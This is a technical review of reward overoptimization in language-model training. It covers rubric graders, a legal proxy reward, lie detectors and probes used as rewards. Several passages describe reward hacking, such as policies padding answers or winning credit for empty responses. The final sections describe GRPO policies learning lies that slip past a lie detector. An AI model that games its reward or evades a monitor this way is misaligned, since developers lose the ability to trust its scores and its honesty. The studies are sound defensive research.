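Under this rule, the budget grows slowly as labels are added. If every answer were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), 3,000 comparisons would support a budget of about 8.0 nats, and 300,000 would support about 12.6, raising the maximum gain by about 25%. If only one answer in a thousand is relevant, the budgets shrink to 1.1 and 5.7 nats. Because p is unknown for real sets of labels and the rule leaves out constant factors, it is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing one from scratch.

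To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with newer and larger models. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then applied best-of-n, with up to 8,192 draws, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true score for each reward model. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

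A curve based on ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the two curves fit that model's data about equally well. For the larger reward models trained on error-free labels, the curve with the square root fitted significantly better. The fits remained good (94.7% to 96.3%) when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. Returns to additional labels clearly diminish very quickly.

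This evidence extends only to about 8 nats, the equivalent of selecting from 8,192 draws. Aouad and colleagues approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same 8,192 answers instead of training a policy, and the labels again came from a model. They name human preferences and actual policy training as the next things to test. The true scores also deviated somewhat from a bell curve, which makes the good fit more impressive but means the theory doesn't fully explain it.

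The theory also helps explain why overoptimization happens. Its ideal reward model gives each answer its expected true score given the comparisons, and an answer that appears in no comparison gets the overall average. With this model, the policy's expected proxy score equals its expected true score, however strongly the developer optimizes. Real reward models extrapolate instead, so they give some unfamiliar answers high scores that no label supports, and optimization pushes the policy toward those answers.

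### The same mistake under training, selection and prompting

A budget in nats doesn't reflect where the reward model's mistakes are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through an example with five possible outputs, so the results can be calculated exactly. It compares two faulty reward models, one that overrates two rare outputs and one that overrates the most common output.

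| Output | Starting probability | True score | Proxy score, rare outputs overrated | Proxy score, common output overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi represents training by the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy, which multiplies each output's probability by e^(λ × score), and increases λ from 0 to 20. Selection is best-of-n with up to 4,096 draws. He represents prompting by a single adjustable number that shifts probability, within a fixed limit, towards the outputs at the bottom or the top of the table. The starting policy has an average true score of 0.31. The next table shows the average true score at the end of each method's range.

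| Method | Rare outputs overrated | Common output overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.60 | 0.04 |

When the reward model overrates rare outputs, training and selection both raise the true score at first. It reaches 0.67 with training and 0.68 with selection, which peaks at eight draws. At a hundred draws, selection is slightly worse than not selecting. With thousands of draws, selection picks output 5 almost every time, because that output has the highest proxy score and is almost certain to be among the draws.

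Training does less damage because the starting probabilities still matter. Output 4 starts out seven times as likely as output 5. At λ = 20, output 5's higher score multiplies its probability relative to output 4 by only about five, so output 4, the better of the two, remains more common. Prompting does the least damage because its one adjustment can't raise the probability of output 5 alone. Moving probability down the table also makes output 3, the best answer, more likely.

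Prompting loses this advantage when the reward model overrates the common output. The policy already produces output 1 half the time, so a modest shift is enough to make it dominant. Under training and selection, the true score falls from the start. A developer who considers light optimization safe because they expect the true score to rise before it falls would be wrong in this case.

The example contains no language model, and the final scores depend on where Wahi chose to end each range, so it doesn't show that prompting is generally safer. Real prompts can also exploit a grader. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of a prompted grader's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the grader's vocabulary. The revised prompt didn't find defects any more precisely.

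Wahi also states how much protection a limit on KL divergence can give. If the reward model's errors lie within a range of width W, a divergence of K nats changes the average error by at most W√(K/2). For proxy and true scores between 0 and 1, W is at most 2, so at 0.02 nats the average error can change by no more than 0.2. At 2 nats the limit is 2, the largest change possible, so the bound guarantees nothing for language models that train or select at 4 nats or more. A useful constraint therefore has to depend on which outputs the reward model can judge.

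### Keeping the policy where the reward model has data

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a constraint, called Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO). BSPO keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model was trained and lets it move freely among them, whereas a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

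To recognize answers unlike the reward model's training data, Dai and colleagues estimate how likely each token (a word or part of a word) would be in that data, given the text before it. An answer counts as unsupported if even one of its tokens has a probability of zero.

They tested this criterion on answers that policies had produced during training. They paired each answer with one that the initial model had written for the same prompt, and checked whether the reward model preferred the same answer as a gold model. It did so for 75.9% of the pairs with supported answers, about as often as on its ordinary test set. For unsupported answers, the rate was 58.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of unsupported answers also increased during training, so a developer who looked only at test accuracy would have increasingly overestimated the reward model.

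BSPO uses the criterion in three steps:

1. The developer trains the reward model to do two things at once: score answers and predict the next token in its own training data. The second task provides the estimate of what is supported. Dai and colleagues found that this didn't noticeably reduce the accuracy of the scores at any of the three model sizes they tried.
2. During reinforcement learning, the training procedure estimates the value of each possible next token, meaning the total reward the policy can expect if it continues from there. BSPO gives an unsupported token the lowest possible value and computes the values of supported tokens in the usual way.
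3. The policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens. Once it does, the penalty no longer affects its estimates for supported ones.

Dai and colleagues prove that, in the idealized version of this procedure, the policy improves at every step until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens. They also report that, in their experiments, BSPO outperformed other methods at preventing overoptimization and at finding good answers within the supported region.

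The proof concerns the reward model's score, so it doesn't rule out mistakes on supported answers. The reward model still disagreed with the gold model on about 24% of those pairs, and a policy can learn to exploit any systematic part of this disagreement. BSPO removes errors that come from unfamiliar text, but it wouldn't fix Wahi's second reward model, which overrates the most common output.

Language models give almost every token a nonzero probability, so a developer has to choose a threshold for what counts as supported. A threshold high enough to exclude answers that the reward model can't score reliably also excludes good answers that use unusual words. Like other detectors of unfamiliar situations, the support estimate is a classifier that the policy could learn to fool. This should be harder than fooling the reward model alone, since an answer has to meet the threshold at every token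 and also get a high score.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

BSPO restricts the policy to suit the reward model. Two other methods instead adapt the reward model to the policy, without requiring on-policy labelling.

OCRM, a method from 2025, uses a standard statistical technique called importance weighting to reweight the reward model's training data as the policy changes. If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write a certain answer, the developer counts that answer three times as heavily when retraining the reward model. Answers that the current policy has stopped writing get less weight. This makes the reward model more accurate on the kinds of answers the current policy writes, without new human labels.

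The difficulty is that a few comparisons soon carry most of the weight. Statisticians describe this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative. For a large set of single answers, plain importance weighting leaves at most a fraction e^(−K) of the original number when the policy has moved K nats. A comparison contains two answers, and if both need reweighting, the fraction is at most e^(−2K). With 100,000 comparisons, this gives the following limits:

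| KL divergence of the policy | Effective number of comparisons, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 nats | 100,000 |
| 1 nat | 13,500 |
| 2 nats | 1,800 |
| 4 nats | 34 |

At 2 nats, the effective number of comparisons is below the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do better than chance. That threshold is only a rough guide here, because their setting differs from a reweighted dataset. Developers can make the weights less extreme, but reweighting then corrects only part of the shift. Reweighting also can't help with a type of answer that is missing from the labelled data, because there are no comparisons to give more weight to. It therefore works best when the policy moves only a little, or moves in small steps with some new labels collected in between.

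An ordinary reward model receives only the text of the prompt and the answer, so it gives the same text the same score no matter which policy wrote it. R2M, published in January 2026, also gives the reward model the policy's internal states, which are the numbers the policy's network computes while it processes the text. These states change during training, so they can carry information about how the policy has changed that the text alone does not.

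A reward model that also receives the policy's internal states must still learn from some other source how those states relate to answer quality, and that relationship may change as training continues. The extra input also creates a new risk, because the policy computes the states on which its own reward now depends. Training could shift those states in whatever direction raises the score, even if the text of the answer stays the same.

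## Rubric graders and a legal reward model in 2026

Rubric-based training makes the reward easier to inspect than a reward model's single score, which doesn't show which features of an answer earned it. Each prompt has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria such as "mentions that the injury is rare after age seven". A second language model, the grader, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If the criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and third, its reward is 0.7.

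Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. The grader is often a general-purpose language model following written instructions, but in training it acts as a learned classifier that accepts or rejects an answer on each criterion. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a reward from an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots. A rubric adds another source of error, because even a perfect grader checks only the listed criteria.

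### Two graders for the same answers

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of prolonged training against rubrics. They trained open Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on either medical prompts, with about 30 criteria each, or science prompts, with about 27. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on a benchmark with different prompts and criteria. The medical benchmark was HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts with criteria written by physicians. The science benchmark was a set of 368 ResearchQA questions that were not in the training data.

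Two graders marked each test answer against the benchmark's criteria. GPT-4o mini, which also supplied the training reward, gave the proxy score. The gold score came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company. Because Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, the researchers used it only for these periodic tests.

In the medical run of the largest model, the gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and then fell 21.5 points, to about 46% at step 600. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models. The decline did not show in the training reward, which averaged 98.0% in medicine and 94.8% in science over steps 400 to 600.

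A constant bias in either grader could not make one score fall while the other rises, but the gold grader's errors might change as the policy changes. The answers suggest a real decline, since late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Every late science answer also reached the length limit, so part of the fall in science scores may come from answers being cut off.

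At step 600 of the science run, GPT-4o mini accepted 89.5% of the criteria, and the gold grader rejected nearly half of those. GPT-4o mini rejected a criterion that the gold grader accepted in only 0.1% of cases. Training had steered the policy toward responses that GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted, because false accepts raise the reward and false rejects do not.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-4o mini's errors on answers from a policy not yet trained on rubrics. Compared with the majority verdict of three stronger models, it wrongly accepted about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the figures at step 600 were 41.5% and 43.4%. The two studies used different policies, questions and reference graders, so training explains only part of the difference.

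### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Rubric Dropout, changes how the reward is calculated:

1. At each training step, the program hides a random share of a prompt's criteria, such as half, but always keeps at least three.
2. It scores all 16 of the policy's answers to that prompt on the remaining criteria. Hiding different criteria for different answers would make their rewards impossible to compare.
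3. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.
4. At the next step, the program chooses again which criteria to hide. Tests always use the full rubric.

This requires no extra grading, because the grader already judges all the criteria in one call.

Without dropout, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward at every step. If the program randomly hides half the criteria, the trick earns reward only about half the time. Genuine improvements also lose half their reward on average, so any benefit must come from the added randomness.

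For example, suppose two answers each lead a rival by four points. The first answer's lead comes from one criterion with a weight of 4, and the second's comes from four criteria with a weight of 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both leads shrink to two points on average. But the first lead is either four or zero, so its standard deviation is 2, compared with 1 for the second. Noisy rewards slow learning, so the policy should learn tricks aimed at a single criterion more slowly than broad improvements.

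Yang and colleagues present this as motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of their results. Dropout would do less to slow a template that satisfies many criteria at once, because such a template also has a broad lead.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout further. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues also tested block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit, so the repeated requirement is hidden about half the time.

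The table shows the average gold score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600 with ordinary dropout.

| Parameters | Medicine, nothing hidden | Medicine, 30% hidden | Medicine, 50% hidden | Science, nothing hidden | Science, 30% hidden | Science, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

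Dropout improved the science results at every model size, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. The largest model still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600 with half its criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout hardly changed the peaks. A developer who stopped the ordinary science run at its peak would have a policy scoring 67.5%, well above the 57.4% kept later in training with dropout. The method is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

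The medical gains are less convincing. Almost every figure comes from a single training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half its criteria hidden. One run averaged 26.2%, the figure in the table, and the other averaged 23.1%, slightly below the run without dropout. A difference of three points can therefore arise by chance, and no medical gain was larger than that. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons, but the largest gain was measured against the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter runs. The stronger run beat both block-dropout runs of that model.

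Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training that needs no grader. They show the policy the rubric, let it write ten answers to each prompt, and calculate how much less probable those answers are when the policy can't see the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the policy's highest score from a panel of stronger graders. On medical prompts with three sizes of policy, stopping when the difference was smallest gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best.

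### What a stronger grader fixes

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against either GPT-4o mini or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive grader. They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the training grader's judgments. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training grader newly counted as satisfied and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

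With the weaker grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker grader in medicine about as much as the smaller policy did.

Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a criterion. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't say, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related idea or just the right topic. When the researchers compared all the graders with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members, so some of its apparent mistakes may be the panel's.

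To test the rubric itself, the researchers then had the panel of three models compare answers from the policy trained with the stronger grader and the original policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 2.91 points less concise, 1.10 less relevant and 0.85 less accurate. For the comparison without rubrics, the researchers instructed the panel to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which probably widened the disagreement.

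In a sample of these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. A stronger grader applies the rubric more accurately but can't check for what the rubric omits. In medicine, using a stronger grader still reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95.

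This also limits what the gold score in Yang and colleagues' study can show. The gold grader used the benchmark's criteria, so it could detect GPT-4o mini's mistakes in applying them, but not padding that the criteria do not penalize. HealthBench's criteria are more balanced than the training rubrics, but 76% of their weight still rewards responses for including something.

### Credit for answers with no content

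Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many language models are unreliable at judging whether an answer matches a known solution, which should be easier than applying a rubric. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed and the policy began to produce very short responses without a solution, which its grader accepted. They then gave a range of graders ten such responses, along with questions and correct answers from five datasets.

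| Grader | False accepts, average | False accepts, worst response and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained as a grader | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added examples of empty responses | 0.1% | 2.9% |

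The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model agreed with human judges on ordinary answers more closely than the 7-billion-parameter model did (0.88 against 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but it accepted empty responses about five times as often. A developer who chose between them by their accuracy on ordinary answers would have picked the grader that was easier to exploit. Asking the graders to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts reduced the larger model's average acceptance rate for empty responses to 50.9% but raised the smaller model's to 40.4%.

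As the last two rows show, training the smaller model on 160,000 labelled grading examples removed most of the problem. Adding 20,000 truncated answers labelled as wrong removed nearly all of the rest, without noticeably worsening the model's verdicts on ordinary answers. The added examples did not include the ten test responses but were similar to them, so the result is only weak evidence of how the model would handle unrelated tricks. Newer general-purpose models may do better than the ones in the table.

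A short trial run can miss a weakness in a grader that the policy would learn to exploit in a longer run. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in a reward by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise, and separately recorded the score without the bonus. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It generally took longer when the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones. In the other two settings, the researchers suspect that the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

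Training with a planted bias can leave a policy worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Irrelevant answers can earn credit even when the grader makes no mistakes. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a reward for factual accuracy that increases when the policy adds true but irrelevant claims. The formula counts every supported claim and gives relevance little weight, so a more accurate fact-checker would not remove the incentive to add such claims.

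### A legal reward that only counts

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a hand-written formula as the proxy reward instead of a learned classifier, so their experiment shows what bad criteria can do even when a program applies them mechanically. The formula was a weighted sum of three features of an answer: number of citations (weight 1.0), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3). They measured each feature relative to the starting policy's typical answers and capped very high and very low values.

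They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks and told it to end every response with its answer. They also recorded a true reward, which they did not use in training, of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a response without a readable answer. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

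The table compares the policy's responses to 320 test questions before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Responses with a readable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |

The average true reward barely changed despite this collapse. It was 0.10 before training, when correct and wrong answers nearly cancelled out, and 0.03 afterwards, when the policy rarely gave an answer at all. A developer watching only the true reward could have missed that the policy had become almost useless, but the share of readable answers would have made it obvious.

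Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention, but their experiment can't show that the policy learned to avoid commitment. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the formula kept rewarding length beyond that point. By the end of training, the average response filled the limit, so many may have been cut off before reaching the answer. A test with a higher limit would help distinguish the two explanations. It's also unclear from the few remaining answers whether the policy's legal reasoning survived. Of about 35 answers, 65.7% were correct, but in a smaller test only one of five was. The study also used only one training run.

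The citations show why surface features make a poor reward for legal work. In the smaller test, the researchers' program found 12 case names in the trained policy's responses, and all 12 passed an automatic check of their form, which can't establish whether a case exists or supports the argument. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports a similar gap in language models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee praised their style, but every model scored zero in the category for legal provisions.

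In the medical and science experiments, the grader caused a large part of the error, and replacing GPT-4o mini with a stronger model removed much of it. In the legal experiment, the error came from the criteria, which required the program only to count features. A stronger grader would not have helped unless the developers had also asked it to judge something else, such as whether the answer was correct.

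Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding a reward for correct answers. This reward would have to exceed two points for a correct one-word answer to score as high as a long response that never answers the question, because a bare "Yes" scores about −1.1 under their formula and responses late in training averaged about 1.0. They also suggest penalizing missing answers, asking for the answer first, capping the reward for length, and counting only citations that appear in a case-law database. They have not yet tested any of these changes.

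## Lie detectors and reasoning monitors used as rewards

The legal formula failed because it did not depend on whether an answer was true. A developer could instead look for signs of falsehood in the policy itself. A language model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state, carry information about whether a statement is true, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A classifier trained on either source can flag answers that look dishonest, and the developer can give those answers a lower reward.

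A policy penalized by a lie detector can avoid the penalty by lying less or by telling lies the detector misses. The reward rises in both cases, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell them apart. If the policy learns to tell lies the detector misses, the developer is worse off than before, because the policy is dishonest and the detector no longer reveals it.

### A lie detector in the labelling

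Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. They assume that a developer has cheap labellers, who prefer a lie to the truth when they don't recognize the lie, and expensive labellers, who recognize lies and reject them. A lie detector decides which answers the expensive labellers review.

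The test used a purpose-built dataset, DolusChat, with about 65,000 examples written by other language models. Each example contains background facts, a user's question about them, and a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts the background facts, whatever the model intended.

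The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers set aside 5% of the examples, with correct labels, to stand for the work of the expensive labellers.
2. They run these answers through the original model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and record the activations in its middle layer at the last token. They then fit a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability that the answer is a lie.
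3. The detector scores the answers in the remaining examples. A lie that it misses gets a reward of 2, a truthful answer gets 1, and a lie that it catches gets −1. Truthful answers that it flags by mistake still get 1, because an expensive labeller reviews them.
4. For each pair, a program picks the preferred answer at random, using the Bradley–Terry formula and these rewards.
5. The policy trains on the resulting preferences.

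Under this formula, labellers prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for detected lies, but that figure matches a reward difference of three points, not two.)

The detector was very good by ordinary standards, scoring a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer about 99.3% of the time. Its sensitivity, the share of lies it catches, depended on the threshold. With a target of one false positive per thousand truthful answers, it caught about 68% of lies, and with a target of one per hundred, about 91%. Catching more than 99% required a false positive rate above 10%. Cundy and Gleave could therefore vary the sensitivity without changing the detector.

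A developer could also have the expensive labellers review answers at random. In DolusChat, half of the answers are lies, so the detector sends many of them for review. With 80% sensitivity and 1% false positives, the developer needs 54,600 expensive labels for 120,000 answers. The same number of random checks would give a lie an expected reward of 0.64, less than the 1 for a truthful answer (the paper reports −0.29, but its formula gives 0.64). Random checks also give every kind of lie the same chance of being reviewed.

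The detector becomes attractive when lies are rare. If 1% of ten million answers are lies, the developer needs about 479,000 expensive labels to use the detector, including those needed to find 3,000 lies for training it. If the developer instead spread these labels at random, they would cover under 5% of the answers, and a lie would have an expected reward of about 1.86, compared with −0.4 with the detector.

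### Honest and deceptive results

Cundy and Gleave compared two training algorithms, both starting from the original model after one round of training on the preferred answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy so that the preferred answer in each existing pair becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy doesn't write any answers during this training.

The other algorithm, GRPO, first trains a reward model on the same pairs. The policy then generates eight answers to each prompt, and training favours those that the reward model scores above average. The lie detector is not used after the labelling, so any information about its mistakes reaches the policy through the reward model.

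The table shows how often three of the trained policies lied in answers to 100 test prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers. In a separate check, it had agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

| Algorithm | Lies caught by the detector used in labelling | Lies in the trained policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in about 22% of its answers, often because the background said someone was forcing it to lie or because the lie was trivial. Training with the most sensitive of these detectors lowered that rate. The difference between 8% and 15% could be due to chance, and the two policies were trained with detectors of different sensitivity.

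A longer series of runs compared GRPO and DPO across many detector sensitivities. GRPO policies were mostly honest when the detector was sensitive, but they lied in more than 85% of their answers once sensitivity fell below roughly 70% to 75%. DPO policies lied gradually more as sensitivity fell, but the rate stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities.

### Why the result changes so sharply

Even with the weakest detector in the table, the labels rewarded the truth more on average than indiscriminate lying. If the detector catches a share s of lies, a lie chosen without regard to the detector has an expected reward of 2 − 3s. At 57% sensitivity this is 0.29, compared with 1 for the truth. Such lies have a higher expected reward than the truth only if the detector catches fewer than a third of them. The deceptive GRPO policy must therefore have learned to produce the kind of lies the detector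 misses, and almost all of its answers scored below the threshold used in labelling.

Exploration allowed GRPO policies to learn to fool the detector. GRPO gave the policy eight scored attempts at each question, so training could reinforce the lies that the reward model overrated. DPO had only one fixed pair of answers per question, which made it hard to separate the features that fooled the detector from everything else in the answers. Cundy and Gleave found that DPO policies lied at close to the average rate at which labellers preferred lies. The policies had learned that lies were sometimes acceptable, but apparently not which ones.

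A detector's sensitivity affects both the average reward for lying and how much the reward model can learn about missed lies. Of 60,000 lies, a detector with 95% sensitivity misses 3,000 and one with 57% sensitivity misses about 26,000. With few examples of missed lies, the reward model can't distinguish them from caught ones and gives both low scores.

To test this explanation, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model directly on the exact rewards, including whether the detector had caught each lie. With this model, policies became honest only when the detector's sensitivity exceeded about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. Gao and colleagues found that better reward models delay overoptimization, but here a better reward model makes matters worse because it reproduces the detector's errors more exactly. How well the reward model recognized missed lies didn't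 explain the whole effect. As sensitivity fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies it recognized rose from about 35% to 55%, while the policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to 90%.

The KL penalty also affected the result by keeping the policy close to a model that seldom lied. Suppose the starting model tells an undetectable lie in 1% of its answers and the reward model has learned the full one-point advantage of such lies. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the starting odds of a lie by e^(1/β), so it lies in about 7% of its answers when β is 0.5 and in more than 99% when β is 0.1, the default in these experiments.

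In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the penalty made much more difference with a detector of about 70% sensitivity than with one of about 90%. With the weaker detector, policies trained with β below 0.05 gave undetected lies around 90% of the time, and the rate of lying fell towards zero as β increased. Answers also became repetitive at very low values of β. These results are consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty helped no more than stopping early, because Cundy and Gleave didn't compare policies at equal KL divergence.

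The honest result at high sensitivity is therefore less secure than it looks from the 8% figure. According to Cundy and Gleave, it depends on the reward model failing to learn which lies the detector still misses. A larger reward model might learn this from fewer examples. But larger models also have clearer internal signs of lying, which helps the detector. The chance that it ranks a lie above a truth rose from 98.1% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 99.5% with a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers trained policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size, though all three were mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies.

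A more sensitive lie detector doesn't always reduce lying if nobody reviews the answers it flags. In a cheaper variant, Cundy and Gleave gave every flagged answer a reward of −1, including truthful ones. With 80% sensitivity and 1% false positives, this would save 48,600 expensive labels. Most answers were honest when sensitivity was between 80% and 90%, but lying increased again above 90%, where the detector flagged many truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that these false positives gave the reward model more information about how the detector behaves. The results are preliminary, and one unusually deceptive policy at 95% sensitivity accounts for part of the increase.

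All these experiments used one dataset in which lies are easy to define, and a formula instead of human labellers, so the exact detector sensitivity below which GRPO produces deceptive models will probably differ in other settings. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies on the relevant kind of text, algorithms with little exploration, strong regularization towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling.

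### Catching the deceptive policy with another threshold

The detector remained partly useful after policies were trained against it. Cundy and Gleave plotted its scores for the three policies in the table and for truthful and deceptive answers from the dataset. The honest GRPO policy's scores looked like those of truthful answers. The deceptive policy's scores were mostly below the labelling threshold, but many were well above those of truthful answers. Training had lowered the scores only as far as the reward required, so a lower threshold would catch many of these lies but also produce more false positives.

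A lower threshold works less well for a mostly honest policy. Suppose that at this threshold the detector catches 80% of lies and flags 10% of truthful answers. About 99% of the flagged answers would be lies if the policy lies 93% of the time, but only about 59% if it lies 15% of the time. The DPO policy is a harder case because the detector gave its answers higher scores overall, even though 85% of them were truthful.

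A developer can use the lower threshold to decide whether to discard a policy. If the developer instead relabelled the data with that threshold and continued training, this would repeat the experiment with a more sensitive detector and more false positives. The scores could then settle just below the new threshold.

### Internal features as a reward against hallucination

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire report a much more favourable result. They used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Like Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, a probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input.

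They trained Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, as follows:

1. Gemma answered long factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, identified the checkable claims and labelled each as supported or hallucinated.
2. The researchers trained two monitoring probes on these labels, one to find claims and one to estimate whether a claim is false.
3. When the monitoring probes flagged a claim, a separate prompt asked the policy to keep, retract or correct it.
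4. Reward probes, trained on Gemini's verdicts about such responses, estimated whether a retraction or correction had resolved the problem. During training, these probes used the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which the policy's training couldn't change.
5. The reward was the probe's estimate multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma supplied.

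Computing the reward with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Ten points of that reduction came from the policy making fewer false claims initially. Another 35 came from the policy inserting retractions and corrections into its answer as it wrote, which made its later claims more cautious. The remaining 13 came from those retractions and corrections resolving false claims. The full system also used best-of-n, using the reward probes to help pick each response from 32 attempts.

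The 58% therefore reflects more than training with the probe reward. An untrained Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. The ten-point reduction is the clearest evidence of the effect of training, since it remains when the policy answers without monitoring.

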